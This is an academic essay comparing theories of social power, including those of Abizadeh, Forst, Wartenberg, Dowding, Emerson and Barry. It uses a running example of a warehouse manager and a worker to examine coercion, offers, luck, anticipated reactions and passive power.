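An intended effect passes all three tests easily. To show that some unintended effects also pass, Abizadeh describes a film producer who uses his control over women's careers to coerce them into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him and start deferring to his artistic judgement on set. A court later sends him to prison. He intended neither the deference nor the imprisonment, but he liked the idea of subservience on set and did not want to go to prison. Abizadeh says the producer exercised power in bringing about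 the deference but not his own imprisonment. His liking for deference is an instance of a more general preference for subordinating women, and that preference explains why he coerced them.

Another of Abizadeh's examples is less convincing. In a story inspired by Roman comedy, a household god arranges that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly, he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. When the master discovers this, he decides to try to treat her well whenever he wants to treat her badly. Abizadeh says that the master favours the bad treatment and brings it about but doesn't intend it. But a master who knows about the trick does seem to intend it, just as a sailor who pushes the tiller right to turn the boat left intends to go left.

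Abizadeh also lets an agent pass the linkage test by favouring a whole set of outcomes, which includes the action itself and the fact that it has effects, rather than the particular outcome. If she also favours her own effectiveness in producing the set, and acts because of that, she exercises power over everything in it. This allows Abizadeh to count the prime minister, the tyrant and the civil servant as exercising power, since they supposedly want their actions to be effective even though they don't care about the particular consequences.

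The set may even contain things the agent regrets. Abizadeh describes a lieutenant whose subordinates come to share his outlook. The lieutenant did not intend this, and he regrets it because he can no longer get advice from different viewpoints. Abizadeh also describes members of the upper classes whose actions foreseeably keep other people in misery. They would prefer to avoid this, but not enough to change what they do. The factory owner is in the same position if she wants her decisions to be effective and would rather have the injuries than miss the order.

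Whether Ana exercised power over Ben when she switched on the program now depends on why she did it. She still wants him there on Saturdays, and her intentional action brought that about, though she hasn't noticed. If she switched the program on to get weekends staffed with less trouble, her wish to have Ben there is an instance of the wish that explains her action, and she apparently exercised power over him without knowing it. But if she did it because head office told her to, and was thinking only about paperwork, her wish to have Ben there doesn't explain her action. She then fails the linkage test, unless she passes by favouring her own effectiveness. A colleague watching her switch the program on could not tell which reason she had.

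### Having power and wanting it

A natural objection to the welcome test is that people can have power they don't want. John Stuart Mill deplored the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. If power has to be welcome, he may seem not to have had it.

Abizadeh replies that the welcome test concerns outcomes, not the power itself. Whether Mill had power over his wife depends on what would have happened if he had favoured some outcome concerning her. The law would have let him have his way, so he had the power, however much he disliked it and even if he refused to use it. He lacked the power to give it up, because freeing her from a husband's legal authority required a change in the law, but he still had power over her.

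Asking the same question about Ana gives a clearer answer than asking about her motives. If she wanted Ben to have his Saturdays off, she could look up the rota and change it. She therefore has power over his Saturdays the whole time, including the weeks when she hasn't noticed what the program is doing.

This also deals with most of the tyrant's case. He has immense power over his subjects, whatever he thinks about when he signs a decree, because he could have them fed if he wanted to. The adviser also has power through the tyrant, and if the adviser gives orders because he wants the subjects to go hungry, he exercises that power in Russell's sense. We can say all this without deciding whether the tyrant enjoys being effective.

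### Favouring one's own effectiveness

It's doubtful that the tyrant favours his own effectiveness. Abizadeh describes him as having only one objective, which is to carry out his adviser's directives. Suppose he would be just as content if his clerks put every decree in a drawer, so long as he had signed it as instructed. Then he doesn't care whether his decrees have effects, so he fails the linkage test. But the clerks do carry out the decrees, and his subjects suffer exactly as they would under a tyrant who enjoyed being effective. If the first tyrant seems to exercise as much power as the second, exercising power can't depend on favouring one's own effectiveness.

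The test may also count too much as an exercise of power. Suppose the almsgiver is pleased that his charity has an effect on the world, and would rather suffer an occasional robbery than stop giving. The robbery is now a regretted part of a set of outcomes he favours overall. If the lieutenant exercises power when his men lose their independence of mind, it is hard to see why the almsgiver doesn't exercise power when the thief robs him. Abizadeh could reply that the almsgiver cares only about being effective in helping beggars. That is plausible, but the upper-class people in the other example may care only about being effective in running their businesses and schooling their children. The test therefore includes both the robbery and the misery or neither, depending on how broadly we describe what each person wants to be effective at.

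The producer's case has a similar weakness. His taste for deference counts because it falls under a more general preference, but almost any two preferences fall under some more general one. Ana's wish to have Ben there and her wish to avoid paperwork are both instances of wanting her job to go smoothly. If that is specific enough, she exercised power over Ben even in the version where she was thinking only about paperwork. Abizadeh requires the general attitude to explain the intention, but doesn't say how general it may be. White saw this difficulty in 1971. He thought that exercising power normally requires a "favorable attitude" to the effects, and chose the word "favorable" because it is so general. But he concluded that this generality makes a precise analysis of power impossible.

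The prime minister is a harder case than the tyrant. She can greatly change the price of bread, but she can't choose how it changes because she can't tell what her options will lead to. If she is like someone pressing unlabelled buttons in a control room, she has power over whether something happens but not over what happens. Abizadeh says that she exercises power in bringing about the results, but it seems more accurate to say that she causes them and has power over very few of them. This distinction matters a good deal to the warehouse owner, who wants to know what Ana can deliver, but less to someone asking whether one person should be in a position to press the buttons at all.

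The three tests explain well why a person can exercise power over something she didn't strictly intend, as long as she wanted it and the want helps to explain her action. They are much less reliable when the agent wants only to be effective. The injuries in the factory owner's case are better described as harm that she foresaw and had the power to prevent, which is enough to hold her to account.

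### Physical force

Because Forst requires power to work through reasons, he excludes all physical force, not only imprisonment. Forst argues that if A handcuffs B and carries him away, A exercises no power over B, because power gets another agent to think or do something and B does nothing. A moves him as he might move a stone or a tree. If A only threatens B, B still makes a choice, because he has at least one alternative, even if it is a terrible one.

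Forst makes the same point about a kidnapper. The kidnapper has power as long as the victim takes the threat seriously. If the victim laughs at him and the family refuses to pay, he can still kill the victim, but doing so shows that he has lost his power over them. Forst (2018), in *Noumenal power revisited*, agrees with Lukes that pure violence is a sign of failed power. This is plausible. When crowds stop fearing a government's tanks, the tanks can do as much damage as before, but the government can no longer use them to make people go home.

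Gilabert's dictators, who acquire rifles and prison cells partly to use them, are the main counterexample. A dictator may jail one dissident simply to keep him away from other people and shoot another because he wants her dead, without trying to frighten anybody. In both cases he gets the result he intends. If he shoots one protester to deter a second, he changes the second protester's reasons but uses only physical power on the first. Gilabert accepts that a holder of power has to be an intentional agent but sees no reason why the person subject to that power must be affected as one. On this view, A has power over B if A can get B "to be or to act" in ways A intends, and being dead or in prison is a way to be. Russell also counted bodily force as power, using the example of a squealing pig that men hoist onto a ship with a rope round its middle.

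Gilabert's other point is that a threat works only on someone who believes the threatener could carry it out. Forst can answer that the belief is enough, since a robber with an unloaded gun may get the wallet too. But the victim still believes that the robber *can* shoot, and Forst needs a word for that ability. He could call it force and keep "power" for what the robber does with it, but he would then have to justify using the words this way, and Gilabert complains that Forst doesn't. *Power and normativity* (2024), a discussion note on Forst, argues that the theory of action also leads to an understanding of force and violence different from his.

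Forst's best reply builds on a remark in his original article that it is "artificial" to consider physical force in isolation. People who use force usually want to frighten the victim or impress those who are watching. Where they don't, Forst can often find power elsewhere. A dictator who has a dissident secretly killed may not intend the death to influence anybody's reasons, but he exercised power over his men when they accepted his order as a reason to kill. This reply explains how dictators come to command so much force. However, it doesn't help with a lone murderer who hides the body, and in the dictator's case it identifies power over his men but not over the dissident.

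Whether physical force is enough depends on what the stronger party wants. If Ana wants Ben off the premises, two guards can carry him out, whether or not he sees a reason to go. If she wants him to load lorries on Saturday, having him carried in won't help, because he can still refuse to work. She has to give him a reason, such as extra pay, a favour or the fear of dismissal. Forst's account fits the second case and explains why people who rule by force alone have trouble getting work done. But in the first case, too, Ana gets what she intends from Ben against his will. It is hard to see why she should count as having power over him when he walks out because he fears the guards, but not when they carry him out.

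## Testing whether one agent controls another's options

Ben can no longer stay, whether the guards carry him out or he leaves because he fears them. Theorists who hold an options account start from this similarity. They ask how far A can control the situation in which B has to choose, and treat what B then does as a separate question.

### Wartenberg's definition

Thomas Wartenberg calls this situation B's action-environment and defines A's power over B, roughly, as the ability to control it. In *Game theory and power theory*, Balzer (1992) divides the action-environment into three parts: the alternatives open to B, B's understanding of them, and the value B puts on each. For Balzer, A exercises power over B by intentionally changing B's action-environment in a fundamental way, and A has power over B if A could do this in some situations. Because the change must be intentional, a driver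 who accidentally injures someone doesn't exercise power over that person, even if the injury limits their options for years. Balzer doesn't settle how large a change must be to count as fundamental.

Balzer's main example is blackmail. A woman learns about a politician's shady past and threatens to tell the local newspaper unless he finds her a job in the city administration. Before the threat, he could ignore her without consequences. Now he has to choose between ignoring the threat, preparing for a scandal, getting her the job and threatening her in return. On Balzer's definition, she has exercised power over him by putting him in this position, even if he threatens her back and she never gets the job.

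Balzer also compares this idea with game theory, where theorists usually take the players' options and payoffs as given and study what each player will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, a district attorney questions two suspects separately and offers each of them a week in jail for confessing if the other stays silent. Both confess and get five years, though they would have got a month each if neither had confessed. The district attorney has power over both suspects because he set the terms, and someone who studies only the suspects' choices may overlook him. A game theorist could represent his power well enough by making him a third player whose move is to choose the deal, but would first have to think to ask where the terms came from.

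Wartenberg treats force, coercion and influence as special cases of his general definition. They differ in what A changes. Force takes alternatives away from B. Coercion leaves B able to refuse but makes refusing worse for B. Influence changes how B understands or values the alternatives.

*A theory of power in small groups* (Balzer, 1992) defines these forms more exactly, though Balzer calls the result a redefinition of Wartenberg's ideas, not a reconstruction. A mother who makes her baby swallow medicine uses force, because her action guarantees the result whatever the baby intends. To coerce B, A must get B to believe that A will do something unpleasant unless B complies, and this threatened act must rule out every option B prefers to complying. To influence B, A must change B's intentions, preferences or beliefs. Influence becomes manipulation when A conceals a goal B's action will serve.

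### Ana's threat

Suppose Ben assigns a value of 10 to having a certain Saturday off and working day shifts next month. He assigns 7 to working that Saturday with day shifts next month, and 4 to having it off with night shifts next month. If Ana says nothing, he stays at home. If she tells him that staying at home will mean a month of night shifts, she replaces the option he values at 10 with one he values at 4. He then works that Saturday, because the option he values at 7 is now the best he has.

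Ana has only made the alternative to working on Saturday worse. Working is still worth 7, as it was before she spoke. This matches Pratto's (2015) description of coercion, in *On power and empowerment*, as making the action the coercer wants the least undesirable one available.

The threat works only if Ben thinks Ana is likely enough to carry it out. Let p be the probability he gives to her doing so, and suppose he judges an uncertain prospect by its average value. Staying at home is then worth 4p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 6p, which is less than 7 when p is greater than 0.5. So the threat can succeed if Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana will carry it out, but not if he thinks she is probably bluffing.

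### Incentives and payoffs

The political scientist Keith Dowding has a similar definition. As quoted by Lukes and Haglund, he defines "outcome power" as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, and "social power" as the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor" in order to bring about outcomes. Ana's threat is a clear case of social power. But Dowding told an interviewer, Boag, that he has no single definition of power, and Pansardi notes that the distinction between outcome and social power plays only a residual role in one of Dowding's later books.

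Lukes and Haglund object to the emphasis on deliberate action. They point out that American companies can often prolong a dispute until their workers run out of money, which makes organising a union more costly. A company may have this effect without a strategy for doing so. But Dowding's definition concerns an *ability* to change incentives deliberately. A company that could raise or lower the cost of organising has that ability even in years when its managers never think about unions. The objection applies better to people who find no deliberate manipulation and conclude that nobody had any power.

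Social psychologists usually define power as "outcome control", which is easy to confuse with the outcome account. When they say that Ana controls Ben's outcomes, they mean that she controls his payoffs, such as his pay, shifts and praise. Their definition is therefore closer to the options account.

It isn't quite the same, though, because Ana could control Ben's payoffs without affecting his choices. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, traces the psychologists' definition partly to John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, who in 1959 distinguished "fate control", or control over what happens to another person, from "behavior control", or control over what that person does. Suppose Ana puts Ben on nights next month whatever he does about Saturday, and this lowers both his payoffs by 6 points. Staying at home falls from 10 to 4 and working from 7 to 1. He is much worse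 off, but he still prefers to stay at home by 3 points. To get him to work, Ana has to make the night shifts depend on what he chooses.

Some experiments on power test only control over payoffs. Pratto describes one by Cameron Anderson and Jennifer Berdahl in which one of two participants decided how to split $10 between them. If the split doesn't depend on anything the other participant does, the one who decides it completely controls the other's payoff but cannot direct what the other does.

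Pratto objects to defining power as control over other people's payoffs. She thinks this definition leads researchers to treat power as domination, even though carers also control much of what happens to the very young and the very old. She also thinks it draws attention away from what dependent people do for themselves, such as quietly avoiding orders. Finally, she points out that the Aztec emperor Montezuma could hire an army and she can fly in an aeroplane, but the definition gives us no way to compare their power because neither has ever controlled anything the other received.

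Her most difficult case is someone who depends completely on a carer who is committed to staying, as an infant may depend on a parent. The infant is unable to end the relationship and the parent is unwilling to. If power is the freedom to leave, they seem equal. If power depends on resources, the parent has far more. But the infant's goals come first, which in other relationships would suggest that the infant has more power.

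Pratto's solution is to stop defining power by social relationships. She proposes that people are empowered when their abilities and surroundings together allow them to meet their goals. A skilled stonemason, for example, can't build a wall without stones. Parietti seems to mean something similar when he says that power refers to "the possibilities open before an actor" (quoted in Busch-Jensen, 2026).

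These definitions and the question about Montezuma both concern power-to, so the question doesn't show that payoff control is a bad account of power-over, which does require a relationship. The committed parent is a more serious problem. She controls nearly everything her baby receives, but she can't bargain by threatening to withhold food if she would never do it. This suggests that we need to ask both what A could do to B's situation and which of those things A would be prepared to do.

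### Outside jobs

Ana's threat also depends on Ben's having nowhere better to go. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory on this point. He held that A's power over B is equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide or withhold, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson takes into account the disadvantages of switching. If a job at another warehouse would be worth 8 to Ben but the longer journey reduces that value by 2, the job counts as worth 6.

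The table shows what Ben does if he can leave. The values for outside jobs already include the cost of switching.

| Situation | Stay at home | Work Saturday | Take the other job | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, no other job | 10 | 7 | none | stays at home |
| Threat, no other job | 4 | 7 | none | works |
| Threat, other job worth 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 | works |
| Threat, other job worth 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | leaves |

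The job worth 6 protects Ben against larger demands, though Ana's threat still works here. Emerson measures power by the amount of resistance that A could overcome. Suppose night shifts are the worst thing Ana can do to Ben. With no other job, he will accept any demand that leaves him with more than 4, so she can overcome up to 6 points of resistance. With another job worth 6, he will accept only demands that leave him with more than 6, and her limit falls to 4 points. With a job worth 8, it falls to 2. Working on Saturday makes his current job worth 3 points less to him, so Ana succeeds in the first two cases and fails in the last.

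However, Ana can harm Ben even when her threat fails. If he leaves for the job worth 8, he loses a position he valued at 10. She couldn't get him to work on Saturday, but she could make his present job not worth keeping. A definition of power based only on compliance would leave out this second ability.

Emerson's theory also shows how Ben could reduce Ana's power over him. He could look for other work or stop minding night shifts. He and the other workers could agree to refuse to cover for one another, so that Ana couldn't easily replace him. Or Ana might come to depend more on something he provides, which would give him more power over her. Emerson insists that dependence usually runs both ways and that equal powers don't cancel out, because each person may still have a great deal of control over the other. Overbeck complains that psychologists have often studied cases where only one side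 depends on the other, though in many companies a manager's pay depends on how well her subordinates perform.

Emerson distinguishes these changes from what he calls cost reduction, where the weaker person comes to mind the demands less. If Ben persuades himself that Saturdays aren't so bad, the value he places on working them may rise from 7 to 9, but Ana could still overcome 6 points of resistance if she wanted something else from him. Emerson's measure therefore avoids the problem that Dahl's formula has when Ben starts to enjoy Saturdays. But Abizadeh's complaint about Weber applies to Emerson too, because a measure based on resistance leaves out what people achieve with willing help.

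### The last ticket

Suppose Ben hopes to go to a concert on Saturday, but a stranger buys the last ticket, so he agrees to work instead. The stranger removed one of his options and changed what he did that day, but it would be odd to say that she exercised power over him.

Balzer's definition gives the right answer here because she didn't intend to change Ben's situation, and Dowding's does because she didn't change it deliberately. Both definitions therefore include an element of the intention account, but they require A to intend only a change in B's situation. That may be easier to establish than what A wanted B to do about it.

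It is harder to decide whether the stranger *had* power over Ben that she didn't use. If fifty people were waiting behind her, Ben would have missed the concert whether or not she bought the ticket, so she never controlled whether he could go. But if Ben was next in the queue, she could have left the ticket for him. If she had also known how much he wanted it, she could have asked for a favour in return. In that case she had some power over him, though it lasted only a minute and concerned one concert.

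The example shows that A controls one of B's options only if A can decide whether B gets it. Changing the option is not enough. Ana can decide every month whether Ben gets day shifts, so her position gives her much more power than the stranger had.

### Offers and baselines

Ana could also get Ben to work by offering him double pay. Suppose this raises the value of working on Saturday from 7 to 12. He works and ends up 2 points better off than if she had said nothing. She has deliberately changed his incentives, so by Dowding's definition she has exercised social power.

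Ana has power over Ben because she decides whether working on Saturday is worth 7 or 12 to him, and his choice depends on her decision. Some people will object that Ben can ignore the offer and keep his 10, but having power over someone doesn't imply harming or dominating them. It would be misleading to leave Ana's influence on Ben's options out of a description of her power, or to call it coercion.

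Balzer counts a payment as a bribe if A hands it over in advance, hoping that B will do something in return. If A pays only after B has acted, Balzer classifies the case as coercion, and he presents this as an example of using theory to correct ordinary usage. It seems more likely that the theory is wrong, since it implies that Ana coerces Ben whenever she promises to pay him after a shift. Withholding the money is a threat only if Ben would otherwise have received it, and here he wouldn't have.

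*An Analysis of Coercion* (1988) offers a better test, which is whether the weaker party loses whatever it does. Ana's threat leaves Ben with 7 or 4 when he could have had 10, so he loses either way. Her offer leaves him with 12 or 10, so he doesn't have to lose anything. But this test also needs a baseline to measure losses against.

Suppose everyone at the warehouse takes a turn on nights and next month is Ben's. Ana says she will keep him on days if he works this Saturday. He can stay at home for 4 or work for 7, the same choice he had under the threat. But Ana has made him an offer, because she has added a better option to the month he was expecting. If it weren't his turn and she had just invented the rule about nights, the same sentence would be a threat.

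What B expects can differ from what B has a right to. Suppose Ben's contract entitles him to day shifts, but Ana has ignored it and kept him on nights for a year. She now says he can have day shifts next month if he works on Saturday. Her proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what she owes him. *An Analysis of Coercion* calls these the descriptive and normative interpretations of coercion. It credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with showing that both often apply to the same case, and regards the resulting ambiguity as harmful.

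The ambiguity is less of a problem for claims about power. In all these versions, Ben has to choose between 4 and 7 because of what Ana decided. We can say that she controls his choice situation without first deciding what he should have expected or what she owed him. But a tribunal deciding whether she *threatened* him has to choose a baseline, and it should say which one it has chosen.

### Persuasion and belief

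Now suppose Ana tells Ben how much the team needs him, and he comes to assign a value of 11 to working on Saturday. His pay, his shifts and the consequences of refusing do not change. If his options consist only of these things, Ana has changed his behaviour without changing his options.

Many writers would still call this power. Wrong lists persuasion and manipulation among its forms, and adds that someone can be manipulated without knowing that the manipulator exists. *Handlung, Willensbildung und Macht* describes power over other people's wants and preferences as a less familiar kind of social power, one that makes resistance less likely from the outset. An account that recognised Ana's power when she threatened Ben, but not when she got him to want what she wanted, would miss some of the most effective ways of directing people.

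Wartenberg can answer that the action-environment already includes B's understanding and valuation of the alternatives. There is good reason to include at least B's beliefs, because threats depend on them. Suppose a company rule forbids Ana to use night shifts as a punishment, but Ben doesn't know this. When she threatens him, his real options are still worth 10 and 7, yet he works to avoid an outcome worth 4 that he would never have received. Andrews University's *French & Raven Power Taxonomy*, a summary of a 1959 classification, defines reward and coercive power by the rewards and punishments that people *believe* the other person controls.

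But this reply can include too much. If every change in what Ben believes or values changes his options, then a colleague changes them by mentioning that it will rain on Saturday or by recommending a film. The options account would then cover almost any way of getting someone to act by talking to them, and would be hard to distinguish from an outcome account. Balzer can exclude the remark about rain by saying that it didn't fundamentally change Ben's situation, but that wouldn't exclude casual remarks that change someone's life.

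Relying on beliefs is also a problem in Balzer's more formal definition. It says that A exerts power over B when both act, A intends B's action while B at first doesn't, and at least one of them *believes* that A's action helps to cause B's. Suppose Ana wants Ben to work on Saturday and lights a candle on Friday, believing that this will make him do so. Ben doesn't plan to work and knows nothing about the candle, but he changes his mind and goes in because he needs the money. All the conditions hold, but Ana has exerted no power over him.

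A better way to limit the reply is to require that one agent actually control what the other believes about his options. Suppose Ana tells Ben, truthfully, that his football match is off. She has changed what he believes about his options, but she had no control over that belief, because his teammates would have told him the same thing that evening and would have corrected her if she had lied. If Ben had no other source of news and believed whatever she said, she could decide whether he thought he was free on Saturday, and she would have power over his choice situation as he sees it.

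The same test applies to what Ben values. Ana may have changed what he wants once without being able to make him want whatever she likes. A person who could do that reliably would have a great deal of power over him, but calling it control over his options would be misleading. A report is clearer if it separates what A can do to B's real options from what A can get B to believe or want. The two kinds of power also need different remedies. A rule against punitive night shifts would protect Ben from actual punishment, but it wouldn't protect him from a bluff unless somebody told him about the rule.

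### Requests and unused threats

When Ana makes an ordinary, polite request and nothing happens if Ben refuses, she may not have changed any of his options, even though asking makes him 50 percentage points more likely to work. Her request is then clearly an exercise of power on the outcome account, but not on an options account that leaves out beliefs and values.

In practice, Ana's request may put pressure on Ben, who knows that she sets the rota and may wonder whether saying no will count against him next month. We could learn more by seeing how often he agrees after someone else takes over the rota. If Ben still comes in 70% of the time when Ana asks, he is probably agreeing out of friendliness or a sense of duty. If he comes in only 30% of the time, and nothing else has changed, her control of the rota accounted for 40 of the 50 percentage points.

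Some evidence suggests that the source of a person's power affects how they use it. Overbeck describes a 1972 study in which David Kipnis found that people who could reward and punish their subordinates used harsher tactics, and took less interest in them as people, than those with only legitimate authority. She suggests that such differences may be of kind as well as amount. If so, two managers who both raise attendance by 50 points may still have very different relationships with their staff.

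The accounts disagree in the opposite direction when a threat changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose Ben now likes working Saturdays so much that he values it at 12. Ana announces that anyone who stays at home will work night shifts for a month. Ben works, as he would have done anyway, but her threat has reduced the value to him of staying at home from 10 to 4. He may not notice this until he wants a Saturday off, for example to attend his sister's wedding.

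If Ana could announce such a rule but hasn't, Ben's options are still 12 and 10. But she has power over them, because she could reduce the 10 to a 4 whenever she liked.

A defender of the outcome account can accommodate both cases by including the choice Ben faces among the things Ana can affect, since what would happen to him if he refused depends on her. But the defender then has to look beyond attendance, because the records would list the same Saturdays whether refusing led to a month of night shifts or to nothing.

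## Separating power from luck and from other people's deference

Attendance records also can't show why Ben comes in when nobody has asked him. Suppose he starts volunteering for 70% of Saturdays, so Ana gets the staffing she wants without asking for it, announcing a rule or changing the rota. She may be lucky that he wants the shifts, or he may be volunteering because of what he thinks she would do if he didn't.

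### Barry's division of success

Brian Barry separated power from luck by dividing success into luck and decisiveness. As Lukes and Haglund quote him, luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is the amount by which trying increases that probability. When Ana asks Ben to work a Saturday, her success rate is 0.7. Of this, 0.2 is luck, because he would sometimes have come anyway, and 0.5 is decisiveness, which equals Dahl's M.

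Now suppose Ana also sits on a committee of three that decides by majority. Each member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, whatever the others do. When Ana votes for one, the other two can vote in four equally likely ways:

- Both vote for it (one way). It passes, and would have passed even if Ana had opposed it.
- They split (two ways). It passes because Ana supports it.
- Both vote against it (one way). It fails.

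So Ana gets her way with probability 3/4. She is decisive with probability 1/2, and with probability 1/4 she would have won without her own vote. The figures are the same when she votes against a proposal. If luck means success without decisiveness, then

success = decisiveness + luck

3/4 = 1/2 + 1/4

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) points out that this equation holds for any voting rule, whatever the probability of each voting pattern. But the shares of success due to decisiveness and to luck can change completely. If the three members always agree, Ana always gets her way but is never decisive, so all her success is luck.

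The phrase "without trying" is ambiguous, however, because it could also mean that Ana stays at home and a coin decides her vote. She would then still get the result she wants half the time. Trying raises her chances by only 1/4 in this case, although she is decisive in half of all cases, because the coin would give her the right result in half of the cases where the other two split. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this relationship to the geneticist Lionel Penrose. In 1946 he measured a voter's power by how far her chance of winning exceeds one half, and noted that this is half her chance of being decisive when the others vote at random. Ana's luck is therefore 1/4 if we compare her vote with the opposite vote, but 1/2 if we compare it with a coin toss.

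Someone can also owe most of her success to luck and still be powerful. Suppose the committee has to be unanimous to approve a proposal, and Ana opposes one. She is certain to win, but she is decisive only if both the others support it, which happens a quarter of the time. Her wins in the other three quarters of cases count as luck, even though she would have won however the others voted. Ana is still powerful on Barry's account, because he measures power by how much opposition an actor could overcome, rather than by whether she is decisive on a single occasion. She could block any proposal against any opposition. Conversely, Lukes and Haglund suggest that Mexico may get its way more often than Costa Rica because its interests are closer to those of the United States, which would make Mexico luckier but no more powerful.

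### Systematic luck

Dowding developed Barry's idea to explain why some groups do well without acting. He measures an actor's power by how likely she would be to get what she wants, if she acted, across the range of preferences other people might have. Her luck depends on what the others actually prefer. Luck in this sense need not be random. Dowding calls a group "systematically lucky" if its members get what they want without having to act because of how their society is structured.

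Dowding's main example of systematic luck is the owners of capital in a country where parties compete for votes. Governments there have to think about the next election and won't risk moving to a socialist economy, so the owners have little need to intervene. Property developers are also systematically lucky when most of a town's residents go along with their plans. Dowding wants to avoid the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them from getting what they want. A large group may fail to organise even though nobody is trying to prevent it.

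He also has a test for telling systematic luck from power. Only powerful people can respond when somebody challenges their interests. Suppose jobs are scarce in Ana's town, so plenty of workers want Saturday shifts for the money. If they all stopped wanting them, a manager with no control over the rota could do nothing, which would show that she had only been lucky. Ana could still use the rota to fill the shifts, so she has power as well as luck, even if she has never needed to use it.

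Lukes and Haglund object that calling such cases luck hides a good deal of power. Owners of capital can constrain a government without taking any political action, because its chances of re-election depend heavily on how they run their ordinary business. A single lottery win may be luck, but when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, the match needs an explanation, and calling it luck doesn't provide one.

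They think the explanation often lies in earlier uses of power. They cite John Gaventa's study of mine owners and miners in the Appalachians to describe how the winners of open disputes can later control which disputes arise, until the losers no longer object. Earlier uses of power may also explain why organising is difficult. In the American South, racist attitudes stopped white strikers from joining black workers against mining companies. The companies benefited from this division whether or not anyone had planned it.

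This is a good objection to ending the inquiry at luck, but it doesn't show that everyone who benefits from past power has power now. Suppose Ana's predecessor broke the union ten years ago, and Saturdays have been easy to fill ever since. His power explains Ana's good fortune, but it doesn't follow that she could have filled the shifts herself or that anybody is deferring to her. Lukes and Haglund agree that the presence of power "always needs to be shown, not assumed". To show it here, we would need to connect the full shifts to Ana.

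### Anticipated reactions

People often adjust their behaviour to how they expect a powerful person to react, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". If they guess correctly, that person never has to react, and an observer sees only what looks like willing cooperation.

Ben might volunteer because he fears that Ana will otherwise put him on nights, because he needs the money, or because he likes her and wants to please her. In each case, Ana sees his name on the sign-up sheet, and the difference between these motives shows only when circumstances change.

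| Change | Ben fears the rota | Ben needs the money | Ben wants to please Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lets it be known that she would rather he stayed at home | stops volunteering | carries on | stops volunteering |
| Someone who doesn't care about Saturdays takes over the rota, but Ana still wants him there | stops volunteering | carries on | carries on |
| Saturday pay falls to the weekday rate | carries on | stops volunteering | carries on |

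If Ben volunteers because he needs the money, his choice doesn't depend on what Ana wants. She may still have a great deal of power over him, because she could keep him off the rota and he would do a lot to prevent that. But his signing up isn't evidence of this power, since he would do it under any manager.

Ben's fear of Ana isn't enough for her to get her way either. Suppose he comes in on Saturdays because he is convinced she wants him there, when she would rather keep the overtime bill down and hasn't told anyone. His fear of her explains what he does, but she gets the opposite of what she wants. For Ana to get her way through Ben's anticipation, he has to be roughly right about what she wants, though he can be wrong about how she would punish him.

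### The godfather

Abizadeh argues that people can wield power in this way without acting. In his main case, a mafia godfather's henchmen know his aims so well that they can guess his wishes. Without telling him about the threat, they kill a police officer who has started to build a case against him, as he would have wanted if he had known.

Lesser mafiosi, who have to plead with and bribe their helpers, envy the godfather because he is so powerful that he doesn't need to. Yet he looks like one of "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others", whom Barry thought we should distinguish from people who exercise power. Abizadeh calls the godfather's kind of power elicitory, or passive. The result comes about through his wishes, not through anything he intentionally does. Of the three tests for exercising power, passive power has to meet only the welcome test, but in two forms: the godfather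 must favour what happened, and what happens must in general vary with what he favours.

A sceptic could say that the godfather's own actions still explain why his men obey him. Perhaps they obey because he killed disloyal men in the past. Abizadeh replies that the godfather exercised power when he built that reputation and now benefits from it passively. The sceptic could also suggest that the godfather has a standing intention to punish any failure. Abizadeh concedes that he would then be exercising power actively, but points out that a man can be disposed to take revenge without ever having considered the matter. A third suggestion is that the godfather rules through what he *would* do if his men failed him. But they would serve him just as well if they wrongly believed that he could take revenge.

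Other versions of the case don't involve revenge. In one, the godfather is a figurehead who can't punish anybody, and his men know it. They follow his wishes because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because his wishes give them an efficient way to coordinate. In another, the godfather is old, can't leave his bed and has no rivals left, but his men still obey him because they have served him for so long that they can't imagine doing anything else.

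Barry might answer that the old man could still give an order, so he has ordinary active power but doesn't use it. But suppose a stroke has left him unable to speak or signal on purpose, and his men read his wishes in his face. He can no longer try to do anything. Everything he gets is now luck by Barry's definition, and he has no power by Dowding's, which depends only on what would happen if he acted. Both definitions are too narrow here, because who gets killed still depends on what he wants. Someone might save a potential victim by changing the old man's feelings, which is the sort of practical reason Abizadeh gives for recognising passive power.

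Abizadeh also imagines a society where people are unusually attentive to how light-skinned people wish to be treated. Someone with darker skin buys a skin-lightening cream, and others begin to treat him as he wishes. He got what he wanted by acting, so even Barry could agree that he exercised power. It would be odd to say that people born with light skin lack this power merely because they get the same treatment without buying the cream.

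### The capitalist who might leave

In Abizadeh's version of a familiar case, the owner of a giant corporation will move it to wherever taxes are lowest. The government knows this and keeps corporate taxes low to avoid an economic catastrophe. It predicts what the owner would do from his position in the economy and his interest in profits, not from his past actions. If he did leave, he wouldn't intend the harm his departure caused.

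The owner passes Dowding's own test for power because he could respond to a tax rise by leaving, though Dowding might also call him systematically lucky. Dowding partly accepts this when he says that politicians may avoid acting against business for fear that businessmen will intervene. The tax rate also depends on what the owner wants, because ministers are afraid of losing him. If he came to need highly educated workers and wanted taxes raised to pay for schools, the government would have reason to raise them.

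By contrast, a household that wants clean water may get it every day from a system that needs no maintenance. If the members of the household came to prefer kombucha, the pipes would still carry water. Abizadeh says they benefit systematically without having power. He can therefore accept Dowding's point that some groups regularly do well without having power, while denying that this is true of everyone who gets what they want without acting.

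### Power without causation

It is harder to decide whether people can have power over a result that neither their actions nor their wishes help to cause. For example, a farmer might leave her rainmaking machine off because it is already raining. Abizadeh counts this as an exercise of power because the farmer is carrying out a plan to use the machine only if necessary, so she leaves it off intentionally.

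Barry would have to call today's rain luck, since she got it without trying. But he could add that she has power in reserve, because the machine would have given her rain if the day had been dry. He and Abizadeh would then agree about what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and disagree only about whether keeping to her plan counts as *exercising* power.

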